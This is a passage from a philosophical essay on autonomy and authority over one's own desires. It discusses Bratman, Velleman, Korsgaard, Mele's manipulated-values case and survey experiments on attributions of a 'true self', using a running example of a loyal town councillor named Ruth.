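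His other example is more troubling for anyone who hopes to change. Kevin cares about both philosophy and his family, and he is torn over how to spend his summer. In a moment of awakening, he judges it best to devote the summer to his family and decides to do so. The decision seems fully his own. But Bratman can count it as Kevin's own only if Kevin already identified with the desire behind it, and he may not have done so before the awakening.

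Perhaps Kevin had a long-standing policy of giving great weight to his family's good, and the awakening only showed him what that policy required. Many changes of heart are like this, but not all. For example, someone who has never thought about animals might visit a slaughterhouse and stop eating meat the same day. If no earlier policy supports her decision, Bratman's theory has trouble explaining why the decision is her own until she has lived by it for a while.

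### One glass or two

Bratman's most concrete discussion of the authority of policies is about temptation. A woman enjoys a glass of wine with dinner and would enjoy two, but a second glass ruins the work she does afterward. She ranks evenings with one glass above evenings with two, so she adopts a one-glass policy. At dinner, she briefly ranks a second glass higher, just this once. Philosophers usually suppose that what it is rational for her to do, relative to her own ends, depends on how she ranks her options when she acts, which would mean she should drink the second glass.

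Bratman offers two arguments for refusing it. The first is based on agential authority: the diner's ranking at the table guides only what she thinks and does at that dinner, while her policy organizes a long series of evenings, so the policy has the stronger claim to represent where she stands. The second is based on stability. Plans would be useless if people constantly reconsidered them, so people have practical grounds for a presumption in favor of plans they have already made. Bratman does not count the earlier plan as an extra reason, because the diner has already taken into account her reasons for adopting it.

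The presumption is weak. A person usually adopts a policy because of how she ranks things, so Bratman thinks it would normally be "policy worship" to stick to the policy if her ranking has changed. The dinner case is different because the woman knows she would regret the second glass and be glad to have refused it, and a planner normally identifies with how she will see things later.

All of this concerns rationality relative to a person's own ends. Bratman says that we could also challenge those ends for failing to track what is good, but that this would be a different criticism. A careful embezzler who keeps to a policy of stealing no more than fifty dollars a week may pass every test the wine drinker passes.

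In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman considers a case without temptation. He adapts Sartre's example of a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French, and supposes that the man cannot compare the values on the two sides. The man decides to stay, then reconsiders and decides to fight. Each decision expresses something he values, so he governs himself both times. Still, Bratman thinks the change makes him less self-governing over time than if he had kept to his first decision.

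Bratman tried to derive this from the function of plans, which is to settle matters for later, but he conceded that their function might be to settle matters only while the person thinks the balance of reasons strongly favors the plan. He therefore adds an analogy with people who act together. When two people paint a house together, each intends to do it partly through the other's intention, and they fit their tasks to one another. Similarly, someone who decides in the morning how to handle an evening interview expects her evening self to fill in the details, and in the evening she takes up her earlier decision. Bratman denies that the two selves strike a bargain, since the morning self will not be there in the evening to respond if the evening self breaks it.

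The analogy may explain why people value this kind of unity, but it does little to help the young man choose. If he joined the Free French because he had come to think he was staying home out of fear, it would be odd to tell him he had let down a partner.

### A motive that nobody can disown

Velleman looks for authority in something more basic than policies. His 1992 article "What Happens When Someone Acts?" starts from the standard account of action, on which a desire and a belief cause a person's movements. He thinks this account leaves out the person. In one example, a man meets an old friend to settle a minor disagreement, speaks more and more sharply, and leaves in anger. He later realizes that he had unconsciously resolved to end the friendship. His desires and beliefs caused the quarrel, but he did not take part in it as he would have if he had decided to end the friendship. *Agency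 and Alienation* quotes Velleman's description of the problem as that "of finding an agent at work amid the workings of the mind".

A motive that plays the agent's part cannot be one that she might examine and reject. A lawyer can ask whether she should let ambition, kindness or fear of poverty move her, and when she does, something other than the motive in question drives the inquiry. Velleman argues that one motive, the desire to act in accordance with reasons, always drives the inquiry. If the lawyer tried to decide whether to keep this desire, she would be looking for reasons, so the desire would already be moving her. She can lose it, for instance in a stupor, but then she stops deliberating.

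This explains how someone can side with the weaker of two desires. If an addict's craving is stronger than his wish to refrain, but he sees better reason to refrain, his desire to act for reasons adds its force to that wish. The two together can outweigh the craving without the help of an extra self. The explanation also stops the regress, because the addict cannot step back from his desire to act for reasons while he is asking which motive to follow.

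Velleman connects the motive with a general theory of reasons. *Possibility of Practical Reason* (Velleman 1996) discusses the view that a consideration can be a reason for someone only if it appeals to inclinations she already has, including dispositions to form new desires, such as a disposition to want apple pie on smelling it. In the essays collected in Velleman (2014), he argues that considerations can count as reasons only because action has a constitutive aim, which determines what counts as success for any action. A belief succeeds by being true, which is why evidence gives people reasons to believe things. On Velleman's account, an action succeeds by making sense to the person who performs it. For example, a woman who forgets why she is going upstairs may stop halfway until her action makes sense to her again.

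It is hard to find one desire that can do everything Velleman asks. Nobody can deliberate without wanting to act for some reason or other. But if the agent's role is to decide between competing motives, that role would require a desire to act for the best reasons, and people can lose that desire and remain agents. A gambler who knows the best reasons favor going home may stay for the excitement, which is also a reason of a kind.

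Ally (2025), in *Action, Reason and Will*, objects that Velleman's theory leaves no room for real self-determination. In Ally's account of it, people act autonomously when they act in accordance with their awareness of their strongest motives, which could describe someone who understands his own conduct perfectly but decides nothing. *Agency and Alienation* argues that we should recognize the agent's place in the world she inhabits rather than look for her among the workings of the mind. Velleman can reply that a theory that posits no self beyond those workings has to find some part of the mind that does what we credit to the person. But a motive that everyone shares whenever they deliberate doesn't show where a particular person stands, since an honest accountant and a dishonest one both want their actions to make sense.

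### The gangster's code

Korsgaard argues in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) that because people are conscious of their own minds, they can step back from a desire and ask whether it is a reason to act. Having the desire does not settle the question. A person answers it by asking whether she can endorse acting on the desire in light of what Korsgaard calls a practical identity, a description under which she values herself and finds her life worth living. A nurse who wants to leave before the end of her shift may find that she cannot do so and still think of herself as a good nurse.

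She could also stop being a nurse. Most practical identities are contingent, and she can ask of each one why she should keep it. Korsgaard thinks that these questions end with an identity that nobody can give up and remain an agent. A person needs some practical identity, because without one she would have no reason to do one thing rather than another. She has this need because she is human, in the sense of being an animal that reflects and so needs reasons. Korsgaard concludes that anyone who values anything must value her own humanity. Korsgaard also argues that reasons are by nature shareable, so anyone who values her own humanity must value other people's as well.

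In a commentary in the same book, G. A. Cohen considers an idealized Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honor. The code matters to him as much as other people's principles matter to them. When it requires something hideous, he may be tempted to run away, but he steels himself and does it. If obligations come from a practical identity that someone endorses on reflection, the Mafioso seems obliged to have people killed.

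Korsgaard replied that the gangster's obligation is in one sense real, because he would lose his integrity if he broke the code. But she thinks he has a deeper obligation to give up the role. Reflection has its own rule, which is not to stop before reaching a satisfactory answer, and if the gangster kept reflecting, he would reach the value of humanity, which his work violates.

This reply can succeed only if the argument for the value of humanity is sound. It isn't clear that someone must value whatever makes it possible for him to value other things. A pianist needs oxygen to care about music, but he doesn't have to think of oxygen as the source of music's worth. And even if the gangster has to value his own humanity, he may say that his rivals' humanity is their concern. Korsgaard answers that reasons cannot be private in this way. If a victim asks how he would like it if someone did the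 same to him, the gangster hears a reason and not just a noise. That seems true, but he can still think that the code outweighs that reason. Ally criticizes a related argument of Korsgaard's, which starts from the claim that people have to deliberate as if they were free and concludes that the moral law is the basic principle of a free will. According to Ally, the moral law doesn't follow logically from that premise.

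Cohen's gangster is much less of a problem for Bratman. If a man has given his family's orders overriding weight for thirty years, that policy represents where he stands, which is an important part of why we blame him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes Bratman's account as coherentist, and on a strict coherentist account, whether a person governs herself does not depend on the content of her plans. Cohen's example therefore doesn't count against the policy's agential authority, but it does show how hard it is to get from agential authority to normative authority.

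### Why be an agent?

Korsgaard and Velleman both try to find norms in what it takes to be an agent. Leffler (2019) defines constitutivism, as this approach is called when applied to morality, as the view that features constitutive of agency explain why moral norms are normative for us. David Enoch raised the best-known objection to it in "Agency, Shmagency" (2006). He imagines someone who grants that agents must have a certain aim but would be happy to be a "shmagent", a creature very much like an agent but without that aim. This person asks why he should care about being an agent in the sense that requires the aim. Enoch compares agency with chess. Trying for checkmate is part of playing, but that gives someone a reason to try for it only if he has a reason to play.

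The usual reply is that people cannot quit agency as they can quit chess. Someone who deliberates about whether to remain an agent is already acting as one. Velleman, quoted by the blogger DRMacIver (2024), finds it odd to ask why we should act for reasons, since "to ask 'Why should I?' is to demand a reason". Anyone who asks the question already accepts that reasons matter.

This works against a person who claims to need a reason for caring about reasons, but it doesn't establish that any particular aim gives people reasons. Enoch holds that being unable to leave an activity does not make its aim worth pursuing. A prisoner whose guards make him play chess every day may find himself looking for good moves and still wonder whether winning matters. Similarly, people may be unable to act without trying to make sense of themselves, yet some of them could have better reason to do something that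 will always puzzle them.

Bratman is open to a similar objection. Levy (2014), in *Normativity and self-relations*, criticizes both him and Velleman for trying to explain normativity by a person's relation to herself. Bratman says a person has reason to keep her plans coherent because otherwise she would fail to govern herself, but we can ask why governing herself is good.

Bratman's answer is more modest than Velleman's. In *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), he asks whether the norms of planning would be stable under a planner's own reflection. Someone who considered giving up planning would notice that she could no longer save for a house, raise a child or promise to meet anyone on Friday. Lund University's description of his lectures there, *2016 Michael Bratman* (2016), presents planning as both a means to things that matter to us and a part of them. What people already care about therefore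 gives them reason to go on planning. This argument would not persuade a person who cared about nothing that plans make possible, but such people are rare, and Bratman does not claim that agency alone could persuade them.

### Ruth's policies

On Bratman's account, Ruth's wish to become wiser has little authority as it stands. The wish is sincere, but it is her loyalty that settles what she will count as a reason when she votes. For thirty years she has given her neighbors' needs more weight than strangers' needs, and this has shaped her budgets, her friendships and the promises she makes at election time.

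The wish would gain authority if she turned it into a policy. She could decide never to vote on a matter that affects the next valley until she has talked to someone who lives there, or to give no weight to the thought that the council has always done things a certain way. She needs to know what such a policy requires of her in a particular case, which "be wiser" doesn't specify, but she doesn't need to know where the policy will lead.

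Franklin explains that Bratman later extended his theory to include "quasi-policies", such as a person's ideal of citizenship. Such an ideal gives weight to some desires and discounts others, but it does not involve an intention to do anything. Acting against it is not inconsistent in the way that breaking a policy is. If Ruth has an ideal of a wise councillor who listens longer than she wants to, her wish already has some authority. But an ideal has to favor some considerations over others, so hers would have to be more definite than a hope of improving in ways she cannot name.

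Bratman's emphasis on stability also favors Ruth's loyalty, since it is the plan already in place. But the presumption in favor of an earlier policy lapses if she distrusts how she formed it, and she has begun to distrust it if she suspects that she learned her loyalty from people who never met an outsider. If she comes to see conclusive reason to change, keeping her old policy would be stubborn. Bratman gives the example of a law student who switches from criminal law to tort law but keeps her overall plan of earning a law degree. Similarly, if Ruth had a standing plan to learn from her mistakes, she could revise her loyalty under it and remain the same self-governing person. Without such a plan, the revision would look more like the young man's switch from staying with his mother to joining the Free French.

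The wine drinker can use regret as a guide because she knows how she will feel in the morning. Ruth, however, will probably regret some of her old votes if she becomes less partial and be glad of them if she stays as she is. She has to decide which of these later selves to trust before she can use her later feelings as a guide.

Velleman's motive may seem closer to what she wants, since wishing to be wiser about what matters is much like wishing to act for better reasons. But she relies on the same motive when she concludes that she should stand by her neighbors. And if actions succeed by making sense to the person who performs them, voting for the next valley might be less successful than voting for her own town, because it would fit so poorly with everything she has done before. She could prepare for that vote by coming to think of herself as someone whose views are changing, but Velleman's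 theory doesn't require her to.

Korsgaard would tell Ruth that being a loyal neighbor is a contingent identity and that she should keep questioning past it. If Korsgaard's argument succeeded, the families in the next valley would have a claim on Ruth whether or not she wished to improve. If only its rule against stopping reflection early holds, Ruth has some reason to keep reflecting, but that reflection may not change her loyalty.

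The AI system could find Ruth's policy of loyalty in thirty years of council records. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) objects that hierarchical theories, including Bratman's, treat autonomy as a metaphysical matter and so have difficulty explaining how people claim autonomy, dispute it and settle those disputes. If Ruth told the system that she no longer accepted the policy, it would be strange for the system to overrule her by citing the records, even if they were the best evidence of how she had governed herself until then.

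Bratman also distinguishes self-government from mere self-management. Ulysses has himself tied to the mast so that he can hear the sirens safely. His plan succeeds, but he does not govern himself while the ropes hold him. If Ruth asked the system to make her loyalty permanent and later tried to change her mind, she would not be governing herself either. As long as she had no wish to change, though, she would keep voting by her own policy, and on Bratman's account she would be governing herself each time.

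## Manipulated wishes and experiments on the true self

Ruth became loyal to her neighbors over thirty years. Suppose instead that someone had put the loyalty into her head last night, along with her approval of it and the judgments that support it. Frankfurt and Watson would have to give the loyalty the same standing in both cases, because in their theories its standing depends only on how her attitudes fit together now. Many philosophers disagree, and think an attitude's origin affects whether it is a person's own. Its content might matter too. In a series of survey experiments, people's views about which desires belonged to someone's true self depended heavily on which desires they thought were good.

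### Ann and Beth

Alfred Mele, a philosopher of action, gave one of the best-known examples of manipulated values in *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann is a philosopher who works extremely hard because her own reflection has led her to value philosophy above nearly everything else. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but has many other interests, and she publishes less than their dean would like. The dean hires brainwashers, who study Ann to learn what makes her so productive. Then, without Beth's knowledge, they erase the values that compete with her interest in philosophy and give her a hierarchy of values like Ann's. Beth wakes up eager to get to her desk. When she reflects on her new priorities, she endorses them completely.

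Mele concludes that Ann governs herself and that Beth, in this part of her life, does not. Yet Beth passes Frankfurt's tests, since she wants to be moved by her desire to work and has no inclination to change. She also passes Watson's test, because in a calm moment she would sincerely defend a life devoted to philosophy. Depth of devotion doesn't distinguish her from Ann either. If the brainwashers were thorough, losing her devotion would now require most of her life to change.

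Bratman can add that a policy unifies a life partly because the person following it refers back to her earlier adoption of it. On the first morning, Beth has no earlier adoption to refer back to, and if she seems to remember one, the memory is false. But this reply weakens every year. After a decade of early starts and declined invitations, her policy will have organized much of her life, and she will remember most of that decade accurately.

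Frankfurt accepts that a person in Beth's position can be fully herself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* explains that for him, what matters is whether a person identifies with a higher-order desire, not what caused it. "Three Concepts of Free Action" (1975) distinguishes a manipulator who controls his victim moment by moment, making him a puppet, from one who gives his victim a stable character and then leaves him alone. The second victim may act freely and be responsible for what he does. Frankfurt later defended this view by pointing out that circumstances beyond our control have shaped all of us.

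This is easiest to accept for what Beth does much later. If she steals a student's argument five years after the brainwashing, the student will not be satisfied to hear that the dean's team made her ambitious. It is harder to accept on the first day. Suppose Beth used to go sailing with her husband every weekend, and she tells him at breakfast that she has lost interest. He could reasonably say that she never decided to give it up.

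The dean also has little standing to appeal to Beth's new wishes. If she asks for a heavier research load, a colleague who knows nothing about the brainwashing has good reason to arrange it. The dean can't justify the load by her request, because he caused her to make it (and the same would presumably hold for an AI system that had shaped the wishes it later consulted). So Beth's wish can have much less authority for the dean than for the colleague, even though its place in her psychology is the same.

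### Conditions on a desire's history

Gerald Dworkin developed a hierarchical theory in the 1970s, at about the same time as Frankfurt. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he called a person's higher-order preferences her "true self". But he also required procedural independence, meaning other people must not have influenced her in ways that subvert her ability to reflect. Hypnotic suggestion and brainwashing are obvious examples of such influence, so Beth fails this condition.

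It is hard to say which influences subvert reflection and which improve it. A teacher who gives a bored boy an exciting novel may change what he wants for the rest of his life, without asking his permission. A list of forbidden methods would rule out brainwashing and allow the teacher's gift, but it would not explain why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this objection to any theory that merely stipulates that certain influences interfere with a person's reasoning.

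John Christman proposes in "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991) that a desire is a person's own if she did not resist its development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention. He adds that her lack of resistance must not come from something that inhibits her self-reflection, and that she must be minimally rational and not deceiving herself. For example, a man might discover that he wants an expensive watch because a manufacturer placed its watches in all the films he loved as a boy. The desire is his own if he would not have minded this influence, but not if he would have tried to stop it, even if he likes the watch.

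It is unclear how to apply this to Beth. When a colleague tells her about the brainwashing, she may say that it was the best thing that ever happened to her work. The old Beth would have done all she could to stop it. If we ask the new Beth, she will judge the brainwashing by the values it implanted. But if we ask the old Beth, we would be rejecting the change because of values that nobody holds any longer, and the same rule would disqualify many ordinary changes. A radical student of twenty might have done anything to avoid becoming the contented tax lawyer she is at fifty. Christman's requirement about self-reflection excludes the new Beth's gratitude only if the brainwashers damaged her ability to reflect, and we need not suppose that they did in Mele's example.

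The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that someone might endorse a desire but not the way she was forced into having it. A violinist whose father locked her in a room to practice may love music and still be angry that he locked her in. She would have resisted the process if she could, but it would be strange to tell her that her love of music isn't her own. Christman later changed his test from whether a person would resist the process to whether she feels alienated from the desire itself, given its history. The new test gives a better answer about the violinist, but it is also easier for the grateful Beth to pass.

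The other difficulty concerns people who freely give up their autonomy. After long and careful thought, a man might join a religious order whose superiors will decide from then on what he should care about. He consented to the whole process, so he has nothing to resist in how his later desires were formed. Yet it seems odd to say that he governs himself when he acts on those desires.

According to Mele, the problem is that the brainwashers bypass Beth's capacities for controlling her mental life. She can assess and revise her values, but the brainwashers change them without engaging that ability. This helps explain why the speed of a change matters less than it might seem to. In *A Christmas Carol*, Scrooge also becomes a different man overnight because of visitors he never invited. But the spirits show him his past and the poverty of his clerk's family, and he draws conclusions from what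 he sees, whereas the brainwashers show Beth nothing.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some theories of autonomy require a person to be able to evaluate and adjust her motives in light of everything else she believes and wants. If an education had left her unable to question her attitudes, her "programmers" would in effect be governing her. These theories often imply that a self-governing person can change her mind when she finds good reason to. They could count Beth as governing herself again quite soon, as long as she can still question what the brainwashers gave her. If she spends a year seriously considering other ways to live and then returns to philosophy, she will have done something like what Ann did, but unlike Ann, she will have judged the alternatives by the values that the dean chose for her.

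### Causes that nobody chose

Ann did not choose the causes of her values either. Perhaps she loves philosophy because an aunt argued with her at dinner when she was six, too young to assess how the arguments were affecting her. If a desire can be a person's own only when she chose its causes, nobody has any desires of her own. She would need values to choose those causes by, and she would have to have chosen the causes of those values too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a version of this the *ab initio* problem. If a person's authority over her life ultimately comes from something she cannot reflectively endorse, it seems to begin with something over which she has no authority.

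Incompatibilists accept the conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think that if events beyond our control determine our motives, the power of those motives does not reflect our own authority. On their view, mind control is only a vivid example of something that would be true of everyone. They therefore agree with Frankfurt that the origins of Ann's and Beth's values do not distinguish the two women, but they draw the opposite conclusion about whether either can govern herself.

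Distinguishing Ann from Beth requires a difference between the aunt and the brainwashers that does not depend on choice. One such difference is that the brainwashers bypassed the capacities for assessing her values that Beth already had as a grown woman. The aunt could hardly bypass Ann's capacities, because Ann had few at six, and the arguments at dinner helped her to develop them.

This does not cover every bad upbringing. Parents in a cult might influence a child as early as the aunt did, but in a way that makes him permanently unable to doubt them. They would prevent his capacity for reflection from developing, so there would be no developed capacity to bypass. The wrong seems to lie in the kind of mind the child ends up with, whereas Beth may end up with an excellent mind and still have a complaint about how she got her values.

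Part of that complaint concerns what the brainwashers destroyed. Imagine that the same team had created Beth from nothing, as an adult with Ann's values and no past. Her values would have come entirely from other people's plans, but it would be much less clear that they weren't hers, because she would have no others. In Mele's case, Beth already loved sailing and presumably had wishes about how she would and would not change, which the brainwashers overrode. So the objection to an implanted hierarchy may rest partly on the authority of the wishes it replaced, and not only on a general principle about where desires must come from.

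For "What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?" (2012), Chandra Sripada asked ordinary people about an agent whom someone else had manipulated, and used statistical models to find out which of their other judgments explained their tendency to call him unfree. This tendency depended on whether they thought manipulation had damaged his psychological capacities, not on whether they thought he lacked ultimate control over what he became. The finding favors philosophers who think manipulation matters because of what it does to the victim's mind, rather than because it shows that he didn't create himself.

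But a model of this kind shows only how people's answers vary together, not which answer led to which. People may also find it hard to believe that someone's mind could still work well after brainwashing, even when a philosopher asks them to assume it. If so, we can learn little from their verdicts about manipulation that applies to Beth, whose mind works as well as Ann's.

### Judging what belongs to the true self

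Many theories of autonomy place no limits on what a self-governing person may want. Dworkin thought she could be a saint or a tyrant, and could even define herself as someone who acts at other people's command. But Huckleberry Finn's case suggested that our moral views might affect which of a person's attitudes we regard as really his. Psychologists and experimental philosophers have since tested whether they do.

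Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) ran three experiments on what people attribute to someone's true self. The one most relevant to Frankfurt concerned a man who wanted to sleep with other men but believed that homosexuality was wrong. According to the summary in *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self*, by De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues, liberals were more likely to attribute the desire to his true self, and conservatives the belief. Both groups judged the same conflict, so its structure cannot explain why they disagreed.

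Frankfurt could answer, as he could about Huck, that believing that a desire is wrong is different from having a volition against it. That is true, but the distinction would explain the disagreement only if liberals and conservatives also made different assumptions about what the man wanted his will to be.

The other two experiments were about people who change. The original samples were small (130 and 201 participants). Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, registered their methods in advance and repeated both experiments with 803 Americans. In the first, each participant read twelve short descriptions of someone whose behavior had changed. Four people had changed for the better (for example, by starting to treat ethnic minorities with respect), four had changed for the worse, and four had changed in morally neutral ways, such as switching between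 a Mac and a PC. Participants said whether each change came from the person's true self, their "surface self", or neither.

On average, participants attributed 2.72 of the four good changes to the true self, compared with 2.14 of the four bad changes and 1.46 of the neutral ones. They also rated, on a nine-point scale, how true each person was now being to the deepest aspects of his or her being. These ratings averaged 6.81 after a good change, 5.23 after a bad one and 5.74 after a neutral one. The effects were clear but smaller than in the original experiment. Partial eta squared, a measure of how much of the variation in answers a factor accounts for once the other factors are set aside, fell from 0.39 to 0.20 for the choices and from 0.33 to 0.22 for the ratings.

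People attributed slightly more than half of the bad changes to the true self, so they did not see it as entirely good. Results also varied by case. When a boss changed for the worse, 233 participants attributed the change to his or her true self, compared with 180 in a similar-sized group when the boss changed for the better, although the ratings for the same case slightly favored the good change.

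The forced choice also mixed what a desire is for with where people think it came from, because Lee and Feldman kept the original definition of the surface self as the things a person has learned from society or from others. A participant who attributed cruelty to the surface self may therefore have been saying that somebody taught the person to be cruel. Liberals may similarly have assumed that the man's belief about homosexuality came from his church, and conservatives that his desire came from bad company. In that case, their moral views would have affected what they attributed to him by affecting their guesses about his history. This can't be the whole explanation, because the ratings did not mention society and showed the same pattern, but the experiments do not cleanly separate a desire's content from its perceived origin.

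In the second experiment, participants read about eight changes that the researchers had classified as liberal or conservative. They rated how much each change came from something that had always been deep within the person. The 414 liberals gave an average of 6.11 to the liberal changes and 4.89 to the conservative ones. The 218 conservatives gave an average of 5.57 to the liberal changes and 6.63 to the conservative ones. The interaction between participants' politics and the type of change was much larger than in the original (partial eta squared of 0.35, compared with 0.04).

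Some of the items were a poor test of political values. The liberal changes included becoming generous after being greedy and no longer vandalizing abortion clinics, which many conservatives would also welcome. This could help explain why conservatives gave the liberal changes fairly high ratings. Lee and Feldman also left out the experiment about the man's desire and his belief, partly because it involved religion. They therefore found strong support for the claim that people's moral views affect what they attribute to a true self, but did not directly test a conflict between someone's desires and his convictions.

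A contribution to Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club* points out that the same pattern appears when people judge others, so self-flattery alone doesn't explain it. When Lee and Feldman asked directly, participants rated the average person's true self 71.8 out of 100 for being morally good and 27.2 for being morally bad. They rated their own true selves 82.8 and 15.0, so there is some flattery as well.

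De Freitas and colleagues looked for people who might not think this way. They gave 280 Americans a misanthropy questionnaire and showed each either six changes for the better or six for the worse. More misanthropic participants were more likely to predict that someone who had improved would go back to behaving badly. But even the most misanthropic thought good changes reflected the true self more than bad ones did (averages of 5.92 and 4.10 on a nine-point scale).

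The same researchers repeated the experiment on good, bad and neutral changes in the United States, Colombia, Singapore and Russia. After they removed people who failed an attention check, 551 participants remained, with at least 102 in each country. In all four countries, participants judged good changes to reflect the true self more than bad ones. This is useful evidence that the pattern isn't peculiar to Americans, but it doesn't show that people everywhere think this way, because the participants outside the United States came from public universities, and two in five of those in Singapore failed the check.

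### Reversing the content

A better test of the hierarchical theory keeps someone's inner conflict the same but reverses which side of it is good. De Freitas and colleagues did something close to this in another study of 280 Americans, some of whom read about a professional assassin named John. In one version, John concludes that he should quit, but the next day the money tempts him and he kills someone. In the other, he concludes that he should carry on killing, but the next day he feels that it is wrong and looks for a peaceful job. He acts against his considered judgment in both versions, but participants were much more willing to say that he showed weakness of will when he gave in to the money. On a seven-point scale, even the most misanthropic participants rated giving in to a bad motive as weakness of will almost four points higher, on average, than giving in to a good one.

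On Watson's original theory, John fails to act on his values in both versions. The participants' answers do not follow that pattern, but this may be because they were reluctant to use a critical phrase like "weakness of will" for something they were glad about. Earlier work gives the researchers a partial reply, since it found that people's judgments about the true self helped to explain how they used the phrase. Drawing on five experiments, Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014) argued that the same idea of a true self explains several such asymmetries. For example, when a person's desires conflict with her beliefs, observers' judgments about whether she values what she does depend on their own moral views. If that is right, even Watson's distinction between wanting and valuing may be less neutral in ordinary speech than he assumed.

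Knobe (2024) goes further in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, arguing that second-order desires don't explain which desires we attribute to a person's true self. He imagines Sandra, who craves heroin and wishes she didn't. Most of us would not attribute the craving to her true self. In the reversed case, Sandra has a strong aversion to heroin, but her friends all use it, and she wishes she could lose the aversion and join them. If her second-order desire explained our first judgment, we should now think that the aversion is foreign to her. Knobe thinks we are more likely to see it as really hers, because in both cases we attribute to her true self whatever draws her toward something good.

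A defender of hierarchy might reply that the second Sandra wants to want heroin only for the sake of company. Lewis could use this reply if he required people to want a desire for its own sake. The early Frankfurt could not use it, because he let people form second-order volitions on any basis. He would have to say that Sandra identifies with wanting heroin and that her disgust is an outside force.

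Knobe suggests a case meant to keep judgments of good and bad from influencing people's answers. A student keeps staying up at night to read about one subject, but whenever she reflects, she concludes that she should study another. Knobe believes that most people would attribute her nightly enthusiasm to her true self rather than her reflective conclusion, but he cites no survey of this case. Frankfurt's hierarchy favors the desire she wants to have. If Knobe is right, ordinary judgments about which desires are a person's own can conflict with that hierarchy even when neither desire seems better than the other.

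The survey experiments count against the claim that hierarchy alone explains which desires people regard as someone's own, but hierarchy may still make a difference. To test this, researchers would have to keep the desire the same and vary the person's attitude toward it, for instance by asking people about an addict who fights his craving and one who welcomes it. People might more readily attribute the craving to the true self of the addict who welcomes it, even if they thought it equally bad in both.

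Frankfurt could also fairly say that he never tried to explain how people use the phrase "true self", since identification is a term in his theory. But he supports the theory with examples that we are supposed to recognize, and the unwilling addict is the most persuasive of them. If we side with the addict's volition mainly because we think addiction is bad, the example gives less support to the idea that his volition is what matters. A cleaner example would be a man who fights a harmless habit, such as humming while he cooks, because it is much less obvious that his humming is an outside force.

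These experiments do not settle what anyone has reason to do. Liberals and conservatives gave conflicting answers about the man who was attracted to other men. If there is a fact about which side of him is better, one group was probably mistaken, and we could not find out which by counting answers. If there is no such fact, the answers mainly reflect what each group values. Either way, moving to a more conservative town would not give him a reason to suppress his desire.

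The same caution applies to Ruth. The families in the next valley would probably regard her wish to become wiser as her true self, since they hope it will make her more generous to them. Her neighbors might say that her loyalty is the real Ruth and that the wish came from books. She could learn from these answers what each group wants from her, but she would still have to decide whether to change.

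## What a wish to grow asks for

Before Ruth can decide whether to change, she needs to know what she is wishing for. She wants better values than the ones she has, but she can't say which of her current values should go. This is a desire about her own desires, so hierarchical theories should help explain it, but Frankfurt's definition of a second-order volition does not fit it well.

### Wanting a desire one lacks

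Frankfurt thinks a person can want a desire to be her will only if she already has that desire. Ruth could easily form a volition of this kind, since she feels some sympathy for the families in the next valley and could want it to decide her next vote. But she doesn't wish for this, because she doesn't know whether a wiser person in her place would feel more sympathy, less, or something she has never felt.

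Frankfurt's physician wants to crave the drug, which he doesn't yet do, but he doesn't want the craving to affect his actions. Ruth wants better values so that she can act on them. It is common to want a new desire and also want to act on it. A man who feels nothing for his newborn daughter, and gets up for her at three in the morning out of duty, may want to love her and to get up out of love instead. Frankfurt could say that the man has a second-order desire to love her and will form a volition once the love arrives. That describes the sequence correctly, but it leaves out that the man already cares what his will is going to be. The omission is odd, because Frankfurt introduces second-order desires by observing that people can want "to be different, in their preferences and purposes, from what they are".

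Ruth wants to be moved by whatever would move a wiser person. The nearest case is in a footnote of Frankfurt's, which Watson reprints with the essay, about a man who wants to be moved by whatever moves his hero. Frankfurt suggests that such a case differs from the standard one in how the man identifies the desire. The man who wants to concentrate on his work identifies the desire by what it is a desire for, while the admirer identifies it only by whose desire it is, which doesn't guarantee that he has it too.

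The admirer has an advantage over Ruth because his hero exists and has motives, which the admirer could discover by watching him for a few weeks. If the hero turned out to be driven by spite, the admirer would probably stop wanting to be like him, so his wish always depended on thinking well of the man. Ruth has no hero whose values she would accept no matter what they were.

Even if cases like the admirer's are exceptions to Frankfurt's rule and Ruth's wish is a second-order volition, it can't do for her what the unwilling addict's volition does for him, because it isn't a wish for any of her existing desires to prevail. A wiser person in her place might be just as loyal, in which case Ruth could get her wish without changing.

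### Named and open wishes

Some wishes to grow are for a specific change. A person may want to care more about strangers, or to mind less what her colleagues think of her. She can plan for a change like this, and her friends can tell her whether it is happening. If she already cares about strangers a little, her wish comes close to being a volition in Frankfurt's sense. Other wishes don't specify the change, like a wish to value whatever is better. Most fall in between. A man who wants to be a better father knows roughly which part of his life he wants to improve, but may be quite wrong about what would improve it.

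A named wish often rests on an open one. A man who wishes he were as frugal as his grandmother might learn that she lost most of her friends because of her thrift. If he then drops the wish, he wanted frugality because he thought it was a better way to live. But not every named wish rests on an open one. Someone who wants to like jazz so that he can enjoy evenings out with his wife needn't think that people who like jazz have better taste.

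Buss distinguishes two aspects of personal ideals that help to explain the difference. An ideal has substance, since anyone who holds it endorses a particular way of being, such as being a good neighbor. It is also accountable to reason, since the person who holds it assumes that this really is a good way to be. An open wish is accountable to reason in the same way but has almost no substance. Philosophers call it "fetishism" to care about being good as such and not about the things that make someone good. A councillor would be open to this charge if he longed to be wise but was bored by the question of who had lost a house. Ruth doesn't seem like him, but her wish will give her very little guidance until she has some idea where her values might be wrong.

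If there are moral facts, "better" means closer to them, and an open wish has a definite object even though Ruth can't describe it. If there are none, she needs another standard. If she uses the values she has now, the most she can expect is to make them more consistent. If she uses the values she ends up with, almost any change will count as growth, because people usually approve of the values they have. Beth, for example, whom the dean's brainwashers made devoted to philosophy, thinks her new values are an improvement. The remaining standard is the values Ruth would have after the right kind of change, but then someone has to say which kind is right and why its results should matter to her now.

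### Wanting to change and wanting to stay the same

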